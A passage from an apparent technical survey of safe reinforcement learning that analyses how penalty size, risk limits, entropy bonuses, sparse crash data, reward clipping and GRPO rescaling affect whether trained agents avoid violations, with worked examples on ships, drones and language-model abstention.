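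The rule did worse in the original version of PointGoal1, where the episode continues after the robot enters a hazard. The robot again committed fewer violations during training than with the other methods, but it struggled to earn rewards. The rough calculation above suggests one reason. When the robot can incur the penalty several times in an episode, the expected number of penalties replaces q. If that number is 1 or more in the worst state, the penalty keeps growing, and a robot that has to cross hazardous ground soon has little reason to move.

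## Route planning when some risk is unavoidable or allowed

A designer who uses the Minmax penalty asks for the lowest violation probability the environment allows, however much task return is lost. When every useful policy carries some risk, this can mean giving up almost the whole task. The designer can instead set the penalty by deciding how much task return is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk.

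### Dead ends

Research on route planning usually assigns each action a cost instead of a reward. The agent knows the transition probabilities and tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops this assumption and allows dead ends, which are states from which the agent cannot reach the goal.

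If the agent can avoid dead ends from its starting state, the designer can make the penalty for reaching one infinite. Any policy that risks a dead end then has an infinite expected cost, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest expected cost from the rest. But if every policy carries some risk, they all have an infinite expected cost, so the planner would rate an ascent of Everest with a 1% chance of death no better than one with a 50% chance.

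A finite penalty makes such policies comparable again. In an example by Kolobov and colleagues, someone has a ticket for a concert that evening in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get them there on time, while with a cheap airline they might miss a connection. Suppose the jet costs 5,000, the airline costs 200 with a 20% chance of arriving too late, and the penalty for missing the concert is the ticket's value, 300. The airline's expected cost is 200 + 0.2 × 300 = 260, far below the cost of the jet, so it is the better choice.

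With a finite penalty for dead ends, a state that can still reach the goal can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose the penalty is 100, and a state has only one action, which costs 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 1% and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost of that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so a planner that minimizes expected cost would choose the dead end over this state.

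With fixed costs and finitely many states, a large enough penalty always makes dead ends cost more than other states. In this example, if the action's cost stays at 1.01 and the penalty rises to 200, the state costs 199.01, which is less than the dead end. Kolobov and colleagues say that raising the penalty cannot solve this problem, but that is only because the action's cost in their example rises with the penalty. However, a designer who chose 100 because a failure actually costs that much can't use a larger penalty.

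Their remedy is to let the agent give up. The agent incurs the penalty P and stops wherever the expected cost of continuing would be at least P. This is equivalent to giving every state an extra action that has cost P and ends the task, so ordinary planning algorithms still work. The remedy suits the concert example, because the traveller can stay at home and lose the ticket. It suits an aircraft in a storm less well, because the pilot cannot end the flight safely by accepting the penalty for a crash.

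### Ranking by goal probability, then by cost

For failures so bad that no finite penalty is large enough, Kolobov and colleagues rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal. They compare costs only between policies with the same probability, and they count costs only over the trajectories that reach the goal.

The planner first computes the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each state and discards every action that would lower it. It then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among the remaining actions, after adjusting the transition probabilities to describe only successful trajectories. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a 90% chance of success or to one with a 30% chance, so the overall chance is 60%. Three quarters of the successful trajectories pass through the better state, so the planner uses a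 transition probability of 0.75 for that state instead of 0.5.

Ignoring the cost of failed attempts can produce odd choices. Suppose a mountain has two routes to the top. On the north route, half of all attempts meet good weather and succeed at no cost. The other half meet a storm, cost 100, and succeed only 10% of the time. On the south route, every attempt costs 30. Both routes succeed 55% of the time overall, and successful attempts on the north route cost only 9.1 on average, so it ranks higher. But counting all attempts, the north route costs 50 on average and the south route 30.

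*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a later criterion that also puts the probability of reaching the goal first, but counts the costs of failed attempts up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. The south route is better under that criterion.

The difference also affects a theorem by Kolobov and colleagues. They state that above some finite penalty, the optimal policies are exactly those their ranking selects. A large enough penalty ensures the highest possible goal probability, for the same reason as in the earlier finite environments. But a finite penalty doesn't cancel the costs the agent incurred before failing. At any large penalty, the south route's cost is lower by 20, so the two methods disagree.

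A penalty below the threshold guarantees little about success. In another of their examples, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. At a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner that minimises expected cost may choose either one.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but say that a sufficient value is usually easy to guess. They tested this on 21 benchmark problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of 500 was enough in all of them, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than ranking plans by goal probability and then by cost. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) agrees with Geibel and Wysotzki that the resulting failure probability can't be told from the penalty's size, and adds that always maximising goal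 probability can be too cautious. Otsubo instead limits the failure probability and minimises cost within that limit.

### A ship that can anchor

Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, calculate how much such limits reduce a ship's chance of reaching a port on a simulated river. The ship has to pass an island while a random wind tends to push it backwards and sideways. It is lost if it hits the island or crosses the edge of the river. It can also anchor in a patch of shallow water, where it is safe but makes no progress. For each required probability of staying safe, the researchers compute the policy most likely to reach the port.

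| Required probability of staying safe | Reaches port | Stays anchored | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |

Requiring the ship to stay safe with probability at least 0.65 has no effect, because it stays safe with probability 0.669 even when it only tries to reach the port. These probabilities are for a grid model of the river that Omidi and colleagues built from simulated gusts, so they would not carry over exactly to continuous movement.

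We can use the table to work out the penalty each safety level implies, counting each arrival as worth 1. Over 1,000 voyages, raising the safety level from 0.669 to 0.85 saves 181 ships but gives up 268 arrivals, or about 1.5 arrivals per ship saved. Going from 0.85 to 0.95 saves another 100 ships but gives up 318 more arrivals, or about 3.2 per ship saved. Omidi and colleagues also report intermediate levels, and going from 0.932 to 0.95 gives up about 4.3 arrivals per ship saved.

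The optimal policy changes when the penalty crosses a threshold ratio between neighbouring policies. A penalty of 1 is too small to make the ship anchor. The optimal policy loses between 12.5% and 17.5% of ships at a penalty of 2.2, and less than 7% at a penalty of 5. If the owner thinks losing a ship is as bad as missing ten deliveries, the penalty should be 10, and the ship should rarely try to reach the port.

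A very large penalty would push the loss rate close to its minimum, which is above zero. As the safety requirement becomes stricter, the number of arrivals given up to save one more ship never falls, so each ship saved beyond the 0.95 level means at least 4.3 fewer arrivals. Only 83 arrivals per 1,000 voyages remain at that level, so even an enormous penalty would save at most 19 more ships per 1,000, and it may eliminate nearly all of those arrivals. At least 3% of ships are therefore lost under every policy.

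Ranking policies by goal probability gives the opposite result. It counts an anchored ship as a failure, the same as a wrecked one, so it selects the policy that reaches the port most often, even though that policy loses a third of the ships. Putting the goal first is therefore a safety rule only if every failure to reach the goal is equally bad. If the agent can stop safely, the designer has to count violations separately.

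### A limit in place of a price

The ship problem is a constrained Markov decision process. The designer specifies a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises task return while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected cost is the violation probability.

When the probability of failure is limited, the best policy may be to choose randomly between paths. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver who may fail at most 1% of the time. Path A has a cost of 20 and fails 0.5% of the time. Path B has a cost of 10 but fails 1.5% of the time, so the driver cannot always take it. If the driver tosses a coin before setting off to choose the path, the average cost is 15 and the failure probability is exactly 1%. The average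 cost is lower than if the driver always took A, although half of the journeys carry a risk above the limit.

The penalty that corresponds to a limit is called a Lagrange multiplier. In this example it is 1,000, because that penalty makes the totals for A (20 + 5) and B (10 + 15) both equal 25. The driver always takes B if the penalty is smaller and always takes A if it is larger. Ono and colleagues prove that with K limits, mixing K + 1 policies is enough, so the driver, who has one limit, never needs to mix more than two.

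The timing of an agent's random choices can also matter. Omidi and colleagues describe an agent that can wait or try to reach a goal. Each attempt succeeds with probability 8%, ends in a violation with probability 2%, and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent has any fixed positive chance of trying at each step, it eventually succeeds with probability 80% and causes a violation with probability 20%. Trying less often only delays the outcome. If the probability of a violation must not exceed 16%, an agent that uses the same probabilities at every step must therefore never try.

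Randomizing once, at the start, does much better. If the agent commits with probability 0.8 to trying until the end, and otherwise never tries, it succeeds 64% of the time and causes a violation exactly 16% of the time. In the river, policies that make one random switch brought a smaller gain. At a required safety of 0.932, such a policy reached the port with probability 0.160, compared with 0.138 for a policy that used fixed probabilities in each state.

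### Learning the multiplier

A designer rarely knows the right multiplier in advance, so many algorithms learn it during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common method. The agent trains on the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, so the multiplier acts as a penalty. Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts it by a rule that *CSPO* writes as

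new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (expected cost − limit)

with a minimum of zero. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it.

The driver's example shows why this may not settle on a good policy. If the multiplier starts at 980 and the step size is 10,000, the driver first takes B, which is 0.5 percentage points over the risk limit, so the multiplier rises by 50 to 1,030. The driver then takes A, which is 0.5 points under the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 980 and the cycle repeats forever. The average risk over all rounds is exactly 1%, but every policy along the way is either too risky or unnecessarily expensive. The final policy is A if training stops after an even number of rounds and B if it stops after an odd number.

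*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that the method converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data, because constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap. With no gap, the best penalised value at the right multiplier, plus the multiplier times the limit, equals the best value within the limit. The example uses costs, so the product is subtracted, and 25 − 1,000 × 0.01 gives 15, the average cost of the coin toss. But this equality does not ensure that the agent picks the coin toss instead of one of the two paths.

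Neural networks usually change their policies gradually, so training is less abrupt than this. But *CSPO* reports a similar pattern, in which the multiplier lags behind the policy, so the agent is unsafe while the multiplier is small and too cautious after it has grown. Its method adds an extra penalty whenever the agent exceeds the limit. This correction is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, to avoid overshooting. In tests on navigation and walking tasks, agents returned to the limit faster than with earlier methods.

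A limit on the expected cost may also permit severe outcomes. *BCPPO* (2026) considers a policy with a cost of zero in 95% of trajectories and L in the rest. With a limit of 25, L can be as high as 500. A trajectory's cost cannot get this high if it has at most one violation with a cost of 1, but it can when costs accumulate, for instance when a robot keeps driving through hazards.

The designer also has to estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. This estimate is poor when violations are rare. A drone that crashes on 3% of flights has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test flights without a crash, so such a record is weak evidence that a drone meets a 1% crash limit.

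### When only one penalty fits

Massiani and colleagues argue that a penalty alone is unsuitable when the designer allows some risk. They return to their two-state example, in which the agent either stays put for no reward or takes a reward of 1 and then fails, with γ = 0.1. They now allow a discounted risk of up to 0.01. A failure counts as 0.1 toward that limit, so an agent that chooses only once may take the reward with a probability of up to 10%. The best policy within the limit takes it exactly 10% of the time.

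No penalty reliably produces this policy. Below the threshold of 10, the agent always fails, and above it the agent never takes the reward, even though the designer was willing to accept some risk. At exactly 10, as before, every mixture from never failing to always failing is equally good, so the agent may still always fail even if the designer knows the right penalty.

The optimal policies at P = 10 also don't depend on the limit. If the designer allowed a risk of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the right probability would be 50%, but the penalty would still be 10. Learning the multiplier more accurately therefore cannot solve the problem, because the agent needs to know the limit as well as the penalty.

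Discounting makes the limit easy to misread. A limit of 0.01 here permits a failure rate of one in ten, not one in a hundred, because discounting gives each failure a weight of 0.1. If the designer counted the failure one step later, when the penalty arrives, its weight would fall to 0.01, and an agent that failed every time would meet the limit.

A risk limit of zero has none of these difficulties. The agent meets it by staying in the recoverable states, and every optimal policy does this once the penalty exceeds the finite threshold from the shelf and satellite examples. The agent has no risk allowance to divide between trajectories, so it doesn't need to randomise.

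When the limit is above zero, the problem matters less if there are many useful compromises between the extremes. The two-state agent has none, so a small change in the penalty takes it from never failing to always failing. For the ship, the price of safety rises gradually from about 1.1 to 4.3 arrivals, and penalties within that range select many different policies. A designer who wanted to lose at most 15% of ships could adjust the penalty until the loss rate was slightly below that, and would give up few arrivals by not hitting the limit exactly.

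### Zero risk or limited risk

Researchers disagree about whether a designer should accept any limit above zero for a catastrophic event. An appendix to *SB-TRPO* argues for zero, because that limit exactly states a requirement such as "the car must never have an accident." A positive limit permits some accidents, and its value depends on an arbitrary judgment of how much risk is acceptable. Designers may then be tempted to treat the limit as a training setting and choose whatever value lets the agent learn, which varies greatly between tasks.

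*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that absolute safety is often impossible. A filter that allows no risk blocks every action with any chance of a later violation, which may be most actions. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that many guarantees of absolute safety assume a known maximum for disturbances such as wind or sensor errors. Real systems rarely have a known maximum, and assuming one makes the controller too cautious. The usual models of sensor error have no upper limit, so designers who use them can only require a high probability of safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps the probability of a violation within a chosen limit throughout training, provided that the designer knows the environment's safety-related dynamics.

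When the limit on the probability of a violation is above zero, whether an action is permissible can depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not arise. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be sent to either of two rooms, that each room has a rewarding action that always causes a violation, and that the limit is 50%. An agent that would take the action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is not. Heck and colleagues use a case like this to show that an observer who sees only what happens cannot enforce the limit without blocking some acceptable policies. People who object to any action that is sure to cause a violation, and not only to the overall frequency of violations, will find it strange to permit the action in either room.

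The argument for a limit of zero is strongest where the agent can avoid all violations and still do something useful. In that case, a positive limit allows violations that the designer could have prevented, and a large enough penalty works without a learned multiplier. Where some risk is unavoidable, no policy can meet a limit of zero. Minimizing the probability of a violation, as in the Minmax definition of safety, avoids choosing a number, but the ship example shows that the agent may then give up most of the task for a small gain in safety. The complaint about arbitrary numbers also applies to penalties, since a penalty of 3 allows some losses, as a limit of 10% does, but less visibly.

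Sometimes zero risk is impossible only because of the state in which the model starts the ship. The simulated ship starts in the river, exposed to the wind, and is sometimes lost before it can anchor. If the model let the ship stay in harbour, the ship could meet a risk limit of zero by never sailing, and the owner would have to decide whether any delivery was worth the risk.

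## Policies kept random by design: no finite penalty is exact

If the agent can avoid every violation, an optimal policy gives unsafe actions a probability of exactly zero once the penalty exceeds the finite threshold. Many widely used algorithms rule out such a policy because they also reward the agent for keeping its choices random.

### A reward for randomness

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. If a policy takes each action a with probability π(a), the entropy of its choice is −Σ π(a) ln π(a). This is zero when the agent always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for entropy at every step, so the agent maximises

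task return + α × expected discounted entropy − P × ρ

The designer chooses the temperature α, which sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. At α = 0, the objective is the ordinary penalised one.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC). In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) say the bonus makes the agent explore more widely during training and, when several actions are about equally good, keep using all of them. They also expect the resulting policies to cope better with unfamiliar conditions. After about two hours of training on flat ground, their four-legged robot could walk up a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs. They credit the bonus for this, although they did not train a robot without it for comparison.

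### Two actions and a temperature

With the bonus, the optimal probability of each action is proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value, including later penalties and entropy bonuses. An exponential is never zero, so every action has a positive probability.

Suppose a safe action earns nothing, and an unsafe action earns 1 and causes an immediate violation. Their values are 0 and 1 − P, so the agent takes the unsafe action with probability

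1 / (1 + exp((P − 1)/α))

| Penalty P | Probability of the unsafe action, α = 0.1 | Probability of the unsafe action, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 52% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.0045% | 27% |
| 2.4 | 0.00008% | 20% |

Without the bonus, any penalty above 1 would eliminate the unsafe action. Reducing that action's probability below one in a million takes a penalty of about 2.4 with α = 0.1 and about 14.8 with α = 1.

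If the unsafe action causes a violation only once in 1,000 tries, its value is 1 − P/1,000, and the penalty must be about 2,400 to make the action equally rare. A penalty of about 1,700 is enough if the designer only wants to keep violations below one in a million, because the agent then needs to take the action less than once in 1,000 times. Without the bonus, the threshold is 1,000.

No finite penalty brings the probability of the unsafe action to zero, for much the same reason that no penalty stopped the drone that could choose any speed. If the agent moves a tiny probability p to the unsafe action, it gains roughly α × p × ln(1/p) in entropy bonus and loses p × P in expected penalty. The bonus per unit of probability is therefore about α × ln(1/p), which exceeds any finite P when p is small enough. But it grows slowly as p shrinks. In the first example, each further tenfold reduction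 in the probability adds only 0.23 to the required penalty.

### How close a penalty can come

Massiani and colleagues extend their earlier threshold theorem to this objective in *Viability of Future Actions*, assuming finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions. They call a policy δ-safe if, in every recoverable state, it takes each unsafe action with probability at most δ. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state.

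The constrained optimum is the policy that maximises task return plus the entropy bonus among policies that never take an unsafe action. No finite penalty reproduces it exactly. But for any temperature and any positive δ and ε, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy is δ-safe and gives each safe action a probability within ε of its probability under the constrained optimum.

As in the proof of the earlier theorem, raising P lowers the values of unsafe actions without limit, while the values of safe actions stay above a fixed level. The ratio of the two exponentials then gives a sufficient penalty:

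P > [ΔG + α × (S_max + ln(1/δ))] / ρ_min

- ΔG is the highest task return that can follow an unsafe action, minus the return that the agent can guarantee after a safe one.
- S_max is the most discounted entropy that the agent can collect after an unsafe action.
- ρ_min is the smallest discounted violation probability that can follow an unsafe action.

In the first two-action example, ΔG and ρ_min are 1 and S_max is 0, so the formula gives 2.4 again. In longer tasks, S_max can matter more than δ. With four actions and γ = 0.95, the agent can collect up to 26 units of entropy after an unsafe action if the episode continues. If the violation ends the episode, the agent loses those later bonuses, which acts as an additional penalty.

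The guarantee limits the probability of each unsafe action at each step, not the probability of a violation over an episode. If P = 2, α = 0.1 and episodes continue after violations, an agent that faces the two-action choice 1,000 times has a 4.4% chance of at least one violation.

### Other ways to reward or limit randomness

Replacing entropy with a different bonus can restore an exact threshold. Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ordinary entropy may produce unsafe policies because it gives even terrible actions a nonzero probability. They prove that this nonzero probability remains whenever the slope of the bonus is infinite at probability zero. If the slope is finite, an action whose value is far enough below the others can have a probability of exactly zero.

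*Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) uses a bonus of this kind, equal to the average of (1 − π(a))/2 over the agent's choices. In the two-action example, the bonus is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unsafe action. The agent maximises p(1 − P) + αp(1 − p), and the best p is exactly zero once P reaches 1 + α, which is 1.1 at the temperature used above.

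Training a language model from human preferences usually involves a related term, which penalises the model for departing from a reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the optimal policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards responses with high rewards. A response that the reference model never gives stays impossible, but no finite penalty on unsafe responses can eliminate one that it sometimes gives. The penalty needed depends on how often the reference model gives the unsafe response. With the same gain of 1 and a weight of 0.1 on the term, reducing that response to one in a million takes a penalty of about 2.4 if the reference model gives it 50% of the time, and about 1.9 if it does so 1% of the time.

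### Why the agent keeps its distance

The entropy bonus also benefits safety. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent must walk past a cliff. A fence removes any move over the edge, so the agent has three moves next to the cliff instead of four. The maximum entropy is therefore ln 3 (1.10) next to the cliff and ln 4 (1.39) elsewhere. With α = 1, the maximum bonus for a step is 0.29 lower next to the cliff.

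The effect also reaches states further from the cliff. Two steps away, the agent can still make all four moves, but one of them leads towards states with fewer options, so the agent makes that move less often. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path runs further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. If the agent maximises only entropy and starts on the left, its most likely path goes to the top-left corner and never reaches the target.

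A large enough penalty has nearly the same effect as the fence, because the agent almost never makes the unsafe moves. But the penalty has to grow with the temperature. Massiani and colleagues find that on the unfenced grid, raising the temperature at a fixed penalty eventually makes the policy less safe.

They expect an agent that keeps its distance to be robust, meaning it still avoids violations when disturbances alter its actions. They support this with experiments and leave a proof to future work. An earlier result, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), is about how well the agent's return holds up when the rewards or dynamics change, so it does not guarantee that the agent stays safe.

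### Tests with disturbances

Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on the pendulum described earlier and on the one-legged Hopper. They trained SAC at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, with 25 runs at each and no disturbances. The description of the experiment gives the Hopper penalty as 500, but the list of settings gives it as 300.

In the tests, the agent always chose its most probable action, and a random disturbance altered that action at every step. Each policy ran for 100 episodes. The table gives the average share of episodes without a violation, for disturbances of up to 50% or 100% of the motors' maximum output.

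| Temperature | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, none | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Without disturbances, the pendulum never fell at any temperature. At higher temperatures, the agent held it closer to upright, which earned less reward but left more room to recover.

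The Hopper results are less consistent, with large differences between runs at the same temperature. Some of the improvement came from robots that learned to stand still, which is safe but doesn't accomplish the task. At a temperature of 1.0, Hopper fell in 11% of episodes even without disturbances. Imperfect training or a penalty too small for that temperature could explain this. The robot tests varied only the temperature, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

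### When the bonus favours failure

Irrecoverable states can also offer the agent many options, because its actions there make little difference. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example in which the agent first moves to a good or a bad state and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever number it picks.

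For continuous choices like this, entropy depends on the width of the range the agent uses, and can be negative. A range of width 2 has an entropy of 0.69, and a range of width 0.2 has an entropy of −1.61. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bad state is worth −0.99 + 0.69 = −0.30, while the good state is worth 0.99 − 1.61 = −0.62. The agent therefore prefers the bad state, although it can only lose there. SAC learned to make this mistake, but PPO, a standard algorithm run without the entropy objective, did not.

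Increasing the loss in the bad state from 1 to 1.4 would reverse the preference, so in this example the penalty is too small for the temperature. A designer who calculated the penalty from task rewards alone would miss the problem, because without the entropy bonus the good state is better even if the bad state carries no loss.

Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in three simulated control tasks where SAC did worse than PPO: steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and walking with a four-legged robot. In the vehicle task, the car was about to leave the path and only a narrow range of actions would bring it back, but SAC gave higher values to a wide range of actions that took it further away. Making SAC ignore the entropy bonus wherever it changed the values substantially mostly corrected the steering and flying. SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including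 Hopper, where its riskier exploration helped it learn.

### Acting greedily after training

The simplest way to remove the remaining random mistakes is to train with the bonus and then always take the most probable action. Massiani and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is perfectly safe once δ is small enough. With four actions, the most probable one has a probability of at least 25%, so it must be safe if every unsafe action has a probability below 25%. So a finite penalty is enough, though its size still depends on the temperature. The policy also keeps the distance from failure that it learned in training.

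Haarnoja and colleagues similarly evaluate SAC with the average action instead of a random one. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) proves for a different algorithm that an agent can train with random noise and still obtain an optimal policy within its cost limits when the designer switches the noise off. The proof assumes that small changes in the actions cause only small changes in expected cost. A cliff edge can break this assumption, since one slightly longer step may turn a cost of 0 into a cost of 1.

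### Lowering the temperature

A designer can instead reduce the temperature during training. Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the error caused by the bonus shrinks exponentially as 1/α grows. In the two-action example with P = 2, halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the probability of the unsafe action from about one in 22,000 to one in 500 million.

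Reducing the temperature α helps only if the penalty is above the ordinary threshold. With P = 0.9, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the probability of the unsafe action from 73% to 99.995%. A lower temperature also gives the agent less reason to keep its distance from failure, so Massiani and colleagues advise against reducing it when robustness matters.

Some versions of SAC adjust the temperature automatically to maintain a minimum average entropy, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose the agent faces only the two-action choice and the minimum is 0.1, about a seventh of the highest possible entropy. The agent must then take the unsafe action at least 2% of the time, whatever the penalty, because the algorithm raises the temperature to match any increase in P. Acting greedily after training still avoids the unsafe action here, because the safe action has a probability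 of 98%.

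## Training runs: penalties that are seldom seen, clipped or rescaled

A trained policy can be unsafe even if the penalty is above P*. An optimal policy weighs every possible violation by its true probability, but an agent that learns from samples has only the episodes it has completed, which may include few violations. Its training algorithm may also clip or rescale the penalty before using it.

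### Crashes missing from the data

Suppose a shortcut earns the drone 1 more than the safe route and causes a crash once in a million flights, so P* is a million. If the agent takes the shortcut on all of its 100,000 training flights, the probability that it never crashes is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. In a run without a crash, a penalty of two million has the same effect as no penalty. The agent would need about three million flights to have a 95% chance of crashing at least once.

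With a penalty of two million, the shortcut's expected return is 1 less than the safe route's. But over 100,000 flights, its average return is 1 more than the safe route's if there are no crashes, and 19 less if there is one. A larger penalty doesn't make a crash-free run any less likely, and it moves the average after a crash even further from the expected return.

Some algorithms also forget the crash. In Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, one crash lowers the shortcut's estimated advantage over the safe route from 1 to about −200,000. Each later flight without a crash removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 116 of them the estimate is positive again. If the agent explores by taking the shortcut on one flight in 20, it returns to the shortcut after about 2,300 flights. Doubling the penalty delays this by only about seven flights through the shortcut. (In the lava gridworld,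 falls were common enough to keep the estimates low.)

Policy-gradient methods have a related problem. They adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected, and they estimate each adjustment from a batch of episodes. If each of n flights has a crash probability of p and the penalty for a crash is P, the expected loss per flight is P × p, and the typical random error in the estimate of that loss is about P × √(p/n). The ratio of the loss to the error is √(np), which doesn't depend on P, so only more crashes in the data would improve it. For 100,000 flights and a one-in-a-million risk, the ratio is 0.32, which means the error is about three times as large as the loss.

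In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) also argue that an agent must violate a constraint often enough for the bad consequences to spread back through its value estimates to the actions that caused them.

### Clipped rewards

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play dozens of Atari games. Scores differ greatly between games, so DeepMind clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to use the same settings for every game. Any penalty larger than 1 therefore counted as 1.

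The harm from clipping depends on whether the task rewards arrive in small amounts or all at once. In the earlier example, the street has a return of 10, and the route between the towers has a return of 11 and a crash probability of 0.001. If the drone earns 1 for each parcel, clipping leaves those rewards unchanged but reduces the crash penalty from 2,000 to 1. The route between the towers then has an expected return of 10.999, which is more than the street's 10, so the optimal policy takes it. If the drone instead receives its whole reward on landing, clipping reduces both 10 and 11 to 1. The shortcut then has no extra reward, so even the clipped penalty is enough to make the street optimal.

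To preserve the ratio between the rewards, a designer could divide them all by 2,000 before clipping. But each parcel would then be worth 0.0005, and a neural network's estimation errors could easily hide a difference that small.

Current methods often rescale instead. In the usual practice, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the algorithm calculates each action's advantage, or how much better the action turned out than expected. It then subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation, because very large advantages change the policy too abruptly and very small ones hardly change it. Unlike clipping, this keeps a large penalty large relative to the other rewards in the batch. But the penalty also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the other actions' advantages.

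### One penalised answer in a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, rescales rewards within much smaller groups. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward only with the other rewards in that group.

Suppose a group has n answers. One breaks a rule and has a reward of r − P, and all the others have a reward of r. The average is r − P/n. The penalised answer is therefore P(n − 1)/n below the average, and each of the others is P/n above it. The standard deviation is

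√([(P(n − 1)/n)² + (n − 1)(P/n)²] / n) = P√(n − 1)/n

Dividing by it gives

advantage of the penalised answer = −√(n − 1)

advantage of each other answer = 1/√(n − 1)

The penalty P cancels out, so in a group of eight the penalised answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether P is 0.01 or a million. In a group of two, any difference in reward gives advantages of 1 and −1. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that keeping only the sign of the difference can change the direction of the average update as well as its size.

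Small penalties can therefore have too much influence. *ViRA* (2026), which trains models to examine very large images, considers a small penalty for one unnecessary zoom. If only one answer in a group of 12 incurs this penalty and the answers are otherwise equal, that answer's advantage is −3.32. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct has an advantage of −1, so training discourages an extra zoom more strongly than a mistake.

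Large penalties weaken the training signal from the task itself. Suppose that, of eight answers, four are correct and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and one breaks the rule and receives −P.

| Penalty P | Advantage of the answer that breaks the rule | Gap between correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| 10 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| 100 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 does little more to discourage the violation, but it removes about 90% of the remaining incentive to answer correctly in that group.

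Rescaling can also help when every answer in a group fails the task. An outcome reward alone would give all the answers an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Li and Shi point out that a penalty creates differences within such groups, so the model can still learn the rule. But it can also learn to do nothing, since only the penalty distinguishes the answers.

### When every penalty acts as 1

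*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a scoring rule meant to stop language models from guessing. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer incurs a penalty P, and declining to answer earns 0. An answer that is correct with probability q has an expected score of q − (1 − q)P, so P must exceed q/(1 − q) to deter it. For a guess that is correct 70% of the time, the threshold is 2.33, so a penalty of 4.5 should be more than enough.

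Under GRPO, a larger penalty may not make the model more cautious. If the model declines so often that a group of n responses rarely contains more than one answer, a lone answer has an advantage of √(n − 1) if it is correct and −√(n − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty then acts as if it were 1, and training encourages any answer that is more than 50% likely to be correct. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when that probability is above 82%.

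Che and colleagues confirmed this by calculating every possible group outcome for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They also trained a small decision layer on top of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the model's other parameters fixed. When answers were rare, the push towards or away from answering was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

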